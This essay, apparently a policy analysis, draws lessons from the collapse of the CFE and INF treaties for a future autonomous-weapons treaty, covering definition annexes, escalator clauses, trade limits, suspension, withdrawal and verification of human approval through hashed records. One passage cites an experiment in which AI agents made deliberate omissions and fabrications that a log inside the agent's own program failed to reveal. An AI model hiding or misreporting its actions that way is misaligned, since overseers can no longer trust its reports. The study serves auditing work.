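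In November 2018, American intelligence gave more detail about the charge. It said Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. The treaty allowed the first test for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and the second for a short-range missile, so the tests showed a violation only if both involved the same missile. Proving this would probably require intercepted flight data, according to The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018). The United States reportedly shared some of its intelligence with European allies, who endorsed the finding, but Russia said it had seen no definitive proof.

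In January 2019, Russia showed journalists and foreign officers a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow, and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away. They had a good technical reason, because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at its canister.

Later evidence supports the American case. A technical analysis, *The Moratorium That Was None* (2025), finds strong indications that the 9M729's range is well above the limit. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine more than twenty times since August, and that one had flown over 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and so has a reason to accuse it, but the range it reported is consistent with the American claims.

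Russia in turn accused the United States of deploying missile defence launchers in Romania, and later Poland, that could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied that the launchers could do so as installed. In August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the treaty, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test made the Russian concern harder to dismiss, though it did not prove a violation.

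Russia also argued that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift. The United States answered that drones, unlike missiles, return to base. This distinction is sensible, but it is not in the definition, which negotiators wrote in 1987, before either country had armed drones of this kind. An attack drone that crashes into its target would be even harder to distinguish from a cruise missile.

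### Talks, sanctions and the appeal of 2007

The parties could discuss compliance disputes in the treaty's Special Verification Commission. The commission met about the missile in November 2016 and December 2017, and technical experts held three other meetings, but neither side accepted the other's account. The commission could act only by agreement, so it could not rule on the evidence or order an inspection, and the treaty's routine inspections had ended in 2001.

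In December 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in making the missile and its launcher, and began research on its own ground-launched missile. The treaty allowed such research as long as it did not include flight tests. These measures put some pressure on Russia to give up its missile, but by the end of 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of them.

Russia was the first to raise the problem of non-parties. In October 2007, three months after giving notice on the CFE treaty, Putin told American ministers that it would be difficult for Russia to stay in the INF treaty unless other countries accepted the same limits. Many of the countries that had missiles banned by the treaty were closer to Russia than to the United States. On 25 October, Russia and the United States jointly appealed at the UN General Assembly for a worldwide ban on these missiles,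 and Russia circulated a draft outline the following year.

The appeal led to no negotiations. China, India, Iran, Pakistan and others would have had to give up missiles that they considered important to their defence, and they were offered little in return. China would have lost most of its land-based missile force, while the United States would have kept its missiles on ships and aircraft. In February 2019 the senior Chinese official Yang Jiechi publicly opposed bringing more countries into the treaty. China lost nothing by refusing, since the treaty already kept American ground-launched missiles out of Asia.

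Another possibility was to limit the ban to Europe, so that the United States could station missiles in Asia. Negotiators had considered a similar plan in 1986 that would have let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe, but they chose a worldwide ban the next year, partly because it was easier to verify. Missiles on trucks can also move between regions, so Europe would have had to trust Russia to keep its Asian missiles in Asia.

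### The decision to leave

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF treaty, mentioning both Russia's missile and China. In December his government gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, citing the Russian violation. Russia also suspended its obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

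Supporters of leaving the INF Treaty argued first that a ban only one side obeyed was unfair. As early as 2015, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the United States would not let Russia gain a significant military advantage from its violation (Reif, 2015, *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*). Five years of talks had also failed to end the violation. Supporters of withdrawal also wanted land-based missiles in Asia, because trucks that carry missiles are cheaper and easier to hide than warships.

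Those who wanted to stay argued that the treaty still restrained Russia, because a violator has to hide its missiles and keep their numbers low enough to deny having them. The Russian arms control expert Pavel Podvig told The Moscow Times (2017) that without the treaty, Europeans would have to worry about missiles near Smolensk aimed at Paris or London, not only about shorter-range ones that could reach Poland. The United States could also have answered Russia with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed.

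The second argument was stronger for Europe than for Asia. The US withdrawal removed no Russian missiles and freed Russia to build them openly. Against China, the treaty restricted the United States and gave it nothing in return. But in 2019 the United States had no missile of the banned type ready and no Asian ally that had agreed to host one, so it could have spent longer seeking a settlement with Russia with little military disadvantage.

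### Deployments since 2019

After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy these missiles in any region where the United States had not deployed them. NATO did not take the offer seriously, because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In April 2024 the United States sent its new Typhon launcher, which can fire cruise missiles more than 1,500 kilometres, to the Philippines for an exercise and then left it there. That July the United States and Germany announced plans to begin stationing long-range American missiles in Germany in 2026.

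In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia formally ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025, and by the end of the year Belarus was hosting the Oreshnik. Russia used it against western Ukraine in January 2026. Several European countries, including France, Germany and Poland, are working on their own ground-launched missiles.

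China has also continued to build missiles. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 500 with ranges of 3,000 to 5,500 kilometres, several times as many as before the treaty ended. This growth began before the United States withdrew, so the withdrawal did not cause it. The withdrawal also did not bring China into negotiations.

### When one agreement has to wait for another

Withholding a revision puts pressure on a rival only as long as the rival prefers the revision to having no treaty. Russia wanted the adapted CFE treaty in 1999 and was willing to close bases in Georgia that it could do without. It valued its position in Transnistria and Abkhazia more, and by 2007 it preferred to give up the treaty. NATO had little reason to notice the change in time, because the delay seemed to do it no harm. Until December 2007, NATO could still carry out inspections in Russia under the old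 treaty, while its Baltic members faced no limits.

The parties could have separated some of the issues. A short agreement allowing Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to join the original treaty would have met one of Russia's main concerns without accepting Russian troops in Moldova. It would have needed the consent of the existing parties, but Georgia and Moldova would have had less reason to refuse. NATO's parallel plan was also sensible, but it came after Russia had given notice, when Russia had less to gain by agreeing.

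Waiting for an outsider to join is riskier, because the outsider may benefit from the limits on everyone else. The United States took this approach again in 2020, when it wanted China to join talks on replacing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. China had a few hundred warheads, while the United States and Russia had several thousand each. Fu Cong, a Chinese official, said China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The United States and Russia extended New START without China in 2021, but it expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

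States negotiating on autonomous weapons could easily make the same mistakes. Some may want to withhold ratification until Russia leaves Ukraine, and others may refuse any limits until China accepts them. Governments have good reason to distrust an invader or fear a rival's arsenal. But before making either demand, a government should decide whether it would prefer no agreement to one without the concession. The CFE treaty ended without Russia leaving Moldova, and the INF treaty ended without China giving up its missiles.

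## Clauses an autonomous weapons treaty could contain

The drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can decide in advance how its parties will respond when a state stays out or cheats. The six clauses below are easiest to compare when applied to the same invented treaty.

A treaty could ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow those that attack missiles, vehicles and other equipment, provided an operator supervises them and can call off an attack. Many governments favour a two-tier approach like this, but SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, notes in its 2026 yearbook that they still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

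Two things then go wrong:

- A non-party invades one of the parties with 10,000 small autonomous drones that hunt soldiers.
- A violator is fighting another party with drones that find people and vehicles but wait for an operator to approve each attack. One night it removes the approval step with a software update.

The violator has broken both of the treaty's rules, but its drones look exactly as they did the day before.

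Each clause could take many forms. The versions below give the comparison some definite numbers.

| Clause | Who decides | How soon it takes effect | Whom it binds or frees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical annex of definitions | Two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of those that operate armed drones | About a year after the proposal | Binds all parties |
| Core ban with no release | Nobody | At once | Binds all parties in every war |
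| Escalator clause for systems that do not target people | The party under attack, then a vote of all parties | Seven days after notice, for 90 days at first | Frees that party toward that enemy only |
| Trade limits | Each party's export officials, using a common list | When the treaty enters into force | Binds parties in their dealings with non-parties |
| Suspension of rights | Two-thirds of the parties voting, after a technical finding | Probably a year or more | Penalises the violator |
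| Withdrawal notice | The departing state | After twelve months, or when its war ends if that is later | Binds the departing state until then |

### Proving that a drone was autonomous

Several of these clauses work only if someone can show that a weapon attacked without human approval, and its hardware may reveal very little about that. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) points out that autonomy may be just a setting on a remotely operated weapon. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) observes that even if an army let inspectors read its control software, it could upload an autonomous version soon after they left.

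Inspectors under the INF treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). No comparable instrument can detect a missing approval step. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to verify, since bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible, but Altmann counts about 40 countries that own armed drones and does not expect them to give these up soon.

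In 2013 two physicists proposed checking attacks afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers and campaigners. Their method has five steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
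2. A computer calculates a "hash" from the record. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
3. A "glass box" at the control station, so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time of the command. A second box on the weapon stores the code and the time of firing.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes. The records themselves stay with the state.
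5. Later, the organisation asks for the record of a particular attack and recalculates its hash. The codes must match, and the command must come before the shot.

Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer help an enemy. The organisation could choose which attacks to examine at random or because something looked suspicious. Random checks would be fairly good at finding a large violation. If the organisation examined a random 1% of recorded attacks, and 100 of a violator's attacks had no human approval, it would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 such attacks, the chance would be 95%.

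This calculation assumes that the violator records its illegal attacks. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which concerns software that acts on a user's behalf, describes an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A protected log kept by the program running the agent revealed none of them, while one kept outside it revealed all 28. A hash proves that nobody has changed a record, but it cannot reveal an attack that nobody recorded. For drones, the outside record would have to come from the enemy, witnesses or satellites. If they showed an attack, the violator's failure to produce its own record of it would itself be evidence.

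The method is also hard to apply to drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target. Altmann suggests that such a drone could send its data to the control station just before the attack. This would work poorly under jamming, when an army has the most reason to let a drone act alone. Altmann also writes that researchers still need to study systematically how states could cheat.

Even a complete record may not answer the legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) distinguishes showing that nobody altered a record from proving the fact that matters in law. A video of an operator approving forty targets in a minute would prove that a person was there, but not that they had judged each target. Gubrud and Altmann wanted the commander to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Armies that already use software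 to find targets would resist such a strict standard.

Kallenborn relies more on evidence that the other side can collect. A captured drone that cannot receive commands probably operated alone, while if it lacks a chip designed for AI, that is strong evidence that it could not have done so. Reactions faster than any human's also suggest autonomy, as do hundreds of drones adapting together to events. None of this is conclusive, because drones following pre-programmed routes can look coordinated, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

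Investigators would have much better evidence against the non-party than against the violator. If one in twenty of the 10,000 drones came down intact, investigators would have 500 to examine. Drones built to work alone might have no command receiver. The violator's drones would still have their receivers and the same chips as before, so investigators would need to recover the software or observe the drones behaving in ways that human control could not explain.

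A newer idea is to prevent the update with tamper-resistant AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that would accept new rules only if all or most participants in an agreement had signed them cryptographically. Such a chip could stop a drone from running without its approval step. But Aarne and Petrie developed the idea mainly for data centres and call its use in weapons speculative. They do not know how to turn an arms control rule into something a chip can check, or how to stop an army from replacing the chip when war begins. Many governments would also hesitate to go to war with weapons whose software they could not change without foreign permission.

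For now, a state that must react within days will have to rely on wreckage and the drones' behavior. Hash codes and records are better suited to penalties that can wait a year.

### Definitions that a majority can change

The first clause would be a technical annex containing the definitions most likely to become outdated. The elements that experts in Geneva adopted in September 2026 require human control without specifying how much. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) describes a range of possible meanings, from the power to cancel or change an attack to direct control at all times. The annex would also have to settle whether a drone that attacks trucks "targets people" when it kills the driver. Gubrud and Altmann wanted the treaty to include from the beginning a process for clarifying its limits, because they expected knowledge of the weapons to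 improve.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has such a process for its limits. Under the version now in force, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 2*, the parties can make agreed reductions larger or faster without amending the text. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of the parties voting can decide, as long as these include a majority of both the developing countries and the other parties voting. The change binds every party, normally six months after official notice.

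The procedure is fast for a treaty. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows that one set of changes the parties agreed in London on 29 June 1990 took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. An amendment from the same meeting, which added new chemicals to the treaty, did not take effect until August 1992. The drafters had reserved the fast procedure for chemicals the parties had already agreed to control, so a state must separately accept controls on a new one.

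The double majority is the most useful feature for a weapons treaty. Suppose 30 of the 100 parties operate armed drones and all 100 vote. Under a plain two-thirds rule, 67 of the other 70 could change the definitions without support from any of the 30 states whose weapons the change affected. Under a double majority, at least 16 of those 30 would also have to agree. The original 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 2* protected large users differently, by requiring the two-thirds to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The parties replaced that condition with the double majority in an amendment that UNEP also reproduces. A weapons treaty should not weight votes by use, because a state could then gain influence by building more drones.

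Changing the annex would not directly affect the non-party's invasion, but it would help the parties respond if the manufacturer tried to sell them the drones by claiming that the weapons target rifles and radios. Within about a year, the parties could decide that a weapon aimed at something a person carries is aimed at the person. The violator might argue that a commander's single approval before launch counts as human control. The parties could reject that reading for future attacks, but they could not use the new definition to punish earlier ones.

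A majority could also abuse the annex. It might define autonomy so broadly that the treaty would prohibit remotely operated drones that a few parties depend on, or it might narrow the core ban by deciding that almost no weapon counts as targeting people. The treaty should therefore bar annex changes that would permit anything the core ban prohibits. The comparison with ozone is imperfect because the right amount of human control is partly a moral judgment, whereas scientists can measure how much damage a chemical does, and the ozone treaty's parties base their changes on such assessments.

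A draft treaty on artificial intelligence, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, separates definitions from the main text even more sharply. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at all mental tasks. Article XIV lets a majority of an executive council change definitions and methods of implementation, but changes to the main text need every party's acceptance. Article III gives the UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states one vote each on the council, without a veto. If members cannot agree within 24 hours, they vote. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended, six could change a definition for all parties. In an emergency, the director-general can change the most important limits alone for up to thirty days.

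The split suits a technology that changes every few months, but the draft divides the two parts in the wrong place. It bans AI training above a certain amount of computation and lets the council change that limit. Because the limit determines what the ban covers, six governments could loosen or tighten the treaty's central obligation as if it were a technical detail. An annex on autonomous weapons would need a higher majority and a clearer boundary.

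The rule for the main text has the opposite fault, because any party can block an amendment, including a violator whose conduct made it necessary. Even if each of 100 parties were 99% likely to accept a proposal and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 37%. Under the draft, a change that the council recommends also counts as approved if no party rejects it within 90 days. This keeps slow governments from holding up a proposal, but any party can still veto it.

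The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the book, has since published a different version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) initially places only the United States and China on the council, because an agreement is easier to change when few states have to consent. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), amendments need only the council's consensus. Two governments could act quickly, but either could block any change, and the other members would have no vote. Arms control has often depended on two powers, but autonomous weapons are cheap enough that many more states can build them, so the Arms Trade Treaty's three-quarters vote on amendments would be a better rule for the main text of a treaty on these weapons.

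### A ban without release and a limited escalator clause

The core ban always applies, so the parties have nothing to decide or dispute about when it takes effect. Even after the non-party invades, the party under attack may not use autonomous drones against the invader's soldiers. It may still stop the invader's 10,000 drones by jamming them or by using autonomous interceptors, which are allowed because they target equipment rather than people. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted to exempt systems that shoot down incoming weapons too quickly for a person to react.

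The ban matters more when the defender fights the infantry that follows. If the invader jams the radio link between the defender's remotely operated drones and their operators, the defender can no longer use them, while the invader's autonomous drones keep flying. A defender that kept its promise could therefore lose soldiers and ground.

The best reason to accept this drawback is the risk of killing legally protected people. In a 2021 paper with Human Rights Watch, the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out that soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are no longer lawful targets. Recognising them often means judging behaviour and intentions, which may depend on a gesture or tone of voice. An invading army's soldiers keep this protection even if their government uses autonomous drones, as do nearby civilians. Better software could weaken the argument if machines became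 more reliable than frightened soldiers at recognising surrender, but it would not answer the objection that a machine should not make the decision at all.

An absolute ban may also drive out the states that feel most threatened, as the landmine ban did. The escalator clause is meant to reduce this risk by relaxing only the treaty's second rule, which requires an operator to supervise autonomous weapons used against equipment. The party under attack would notify the others and provide evidence. After seven days, it could let its anti-vehicle drones keep attacking when jamming cut them off from their operators. This exemption would end after 90 days unless a majority of the parties extended it, and would end no later than the war itself.

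The seven-day delay is a compromise. The London Naval Treaty required three months, which suited battleships but would be far too long for software. Without a delay, other parties would have no chance to examine the evidence. The clause would probably work well enough against the non-party, because the defender would soon have wreckage to show. A party fighting the violator would have the same right but a weaker case, because the violator would say that operators had approved every attack, and its wrecked drones would look lawful.

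False alarms could also trigger a release clause. In 1938 Japan refused to deny reports of oversized battleships, which was enough to trigger the London treaty's clause and would have been even if the reports had been false. There would be many more chances for error with drones. If investigators wrongly judged 1% of remotely operated attacks to be autonomous, a war with 5,000 such attacks would produce 50 false findings. A government that wanted to be free of the rule could use one of them to invoke the clause.

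The treaty could require a pattern of attacks, physical evidence from several drones and an opinion from the organisation's technical staff. These conditions would reduce errors but delay the release, so an honest defender might have to fight under the stricter rule for weeks. The clause's narrow scope is a more reliable safeguard, because a mistaken release would only let one party supervise its anti-vehicle drones less closely for up to 90 days. A drone could still mistake an ambulance for an army truck, with disastrous results, but the ban on hunting people would remain in force.

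### Trade limits and other terms for non-parties

Trade limits can put pressure on a state that refuses to join, which neither the annex nor the core ban does. UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to the Montreal Protocol to stop importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-parties in January 1990, and to stop exporting them to non-parties in January 1993. Parties must also discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. Non-parties did not need to agree to these rules, because the rules govern only the parties' own trade.

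Two exceptions in Article 4 would be useful in a weapons treaty. Under the first, parties may trade with a non-party if they find at a meeting that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted the data to prove it. A state unwilling to join can therefore avoid the trade restrictions by following the rules. Under the second, a party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. A weapons treaty could likewise let a state reject a new definition in the annex, on condition that the other parties stopped supplying it with the weapons concerned.

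Every state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Its restrictions on trade with non-parties probably contributed to this, but so did money for developing countries and the arrival of substitutes for the banned chemicals. Drone parts are harder to control than those chemicals because a small drone needs cameras, motors and processors that are also in civilian products, and a large producer might itself be outside an autonomous weapons treaty.

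In the hypothetical war, trade limits would not stop the first 10,000 drones. They might matter later, because drone wars use up equipment quickly. Kallenborn writes that Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones. If the parties included the main suppliers of suitable chips or sensors, the invader would struggle to replace its losses. The limits would apply to the violator only if the treaty extended them to parties under suspension. Governments could also use the clause to protect their own drone manufacturers from foreign competition. The parties should therefore agree on the list of restricted goods, and a state that cuts off trade should have to justify the decision to the others.

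If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* treats non-parties much more harshly. It would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Under *Article XII*, a party may act against any state, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage or destroy the equipment. The council reviews the action, but the party does not need its permission beforehand.

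These terms go beyond what a treaty can do. The parties can promise not to treat such attacks on one another as aggression, but a non-party has made no such promise. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The draft relies on self-defence, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the threat may require action before an attack. Most governments reject self-defence against a danger that is not imminent, and a secret computing centre would be a hard case for that position. The argument is weaker still for autonomous weapons. A drone factory endangers neighbouring states but not everyone on Earth, and a clause that allowed any party to bomb one could start the wars that the treaty was meant to make less destructive.

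Incentives to join are a better idea to borrow. Scher and colleagues note that members of their agreement could keep using their AI chips under supervision, and they suggest also offering security and access to computing. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could promise jammers, interceptors and technical help to any member attacked with banned drones. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar provision for victims of chemical attacks. Such aid would reach the defender in the hypothetical war before sanctions weakened the invader, and it would give threatened states a reason to stay in the treaty.

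### Suspension and withdrawal

A non-party has no vote or seat to lose, so suspending rights affects only a party that breaks the rules. The technical staff would first examine the attack records, wreckage and witness reports. If they found that the violator had removed the human approval step, the parties would give it a deadline to restore it and open its records. If it refused, a two-thirds vote could suspend its right to vote and hold office, but all its duties would continue.

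This procedure would probably take longer than the war. In Syria's case, four years passed between the chemical attacks and the suspension. A War on the Rocks article about agreements on AI chips suggests deciding in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are, which would save some time. An autonomous weapons treaty could list removing an approval step and refusing to produce records as significant breaches, so the parties would only have to argue about the facts.

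*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no challenge inspection has ever taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention. One likely reason is that requesting one means publicly accusing another government before having proof. Random checks of attack records would avoid this problem, because a violator would receive the same kind of request as everyone else.

A bloc could use suspension to silence a rival. If 40 of the 100 parties abstained, 40 votes would be enough for a two-thirds majority of those voting. The treaty could also require at least 51 votes in favour and bar any vote until a technical finding has been published. The accused state should be able to reply but not vote on its own case.

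The treaty could require twelve months' notice to withdraw, and keep a state at war bound until the war ends if that takes longer. A state that broke the rules could then not leave as soon as investigators asked for its records, and it would still have to answer for attacks it made before leaving. The clause would not affect a state that never joined. It would also bind a party that was invaded for the whole war, which could push that party's neighbours to leave before they were at war themselves, as happened with the landmine ban.

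A departing state could also spend the year writing and testing prohibited software in secret. Article XV of the draft AI treaty addresses a similar problem by requiring a state to give twelve months' notice of withdrawal and, during that time, hand over its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. The state remains exposed to sabotage or attack after leaving. Few governments would accept such conditions even for chips, which inspectors can count. Drone software is easy to copy and hide, so the parties to a weapons treaty could never be sure that a departing state had given it up.

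### Objections from large powers and legislatures

Large military powers may refuse to join a treaty in which other states can outvote them. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that President Trump promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in his 2025 National Security Strategy. A government with that aim is unlikely to let a conference of 100 states decide how much human control its drones need.

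Drafters could meet this objection in part with the double majority, or by letting a party reject a new definition and accept the trade limits instead. With the double majority, however, the large powers could block every change if they formed a majority of the states that operate armed drones. A state allowed to reject definitions would reject the ones that most affected its own weapons. But that state would still have accepted the core ban, a step that neither Russia nor the United States has been willing to consider so far.

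The other option is to begin without these states. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, supports a treaty among a coalition of willing governments, though it acknowledges that this would not immediately bind the largest military powers. It also finds that the most durable verification systems appeared when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. If so, large powers may accept glass boxes on their drones only once the threat from r 

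rivals' drones worries them more than limits on their own. The War on the Rocks article similarly argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A coalition could still test the technology among its members, so that a working system is available if the large powers change their minds.

Legislatures may object to a treaty that can change after they have approved it. In the United States, ratification needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Altmann recalls that doubts about verification were a major issue in the Senate debate on the nuclear test ban, and that governments have sometimes used such doubts as a pretext for opposing arms control. An annex that foreign governments could rewrite would give opponents another argument, and a fair one, because voters can remove the legislators who approve a treaty but not the diplomats who rewrite its annex.

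American law on the ozone layer shows both the difficulty and a possible answer. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. However, Congress had already agreed to one limited kind of change by including the protocol's adjustments in the Clean Air Act's definition of the treaty.

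Governments could ask their legislatures for similar approval of a weapons annex. The legislature would know which definitions the parties could change and by what majority, and it would have the six months between notice and entry into force to object. A right to object would slow changes to the annex and leave some parties not bound by a new definition. The escalator clause, by contrast, loosens a duty and needs no new consent under international law. Seven days would give a legislature very little time to debate whether its army should use unsupervised weapons, so a country that wanted its legislature to decide would have to require this in its own law before a war.
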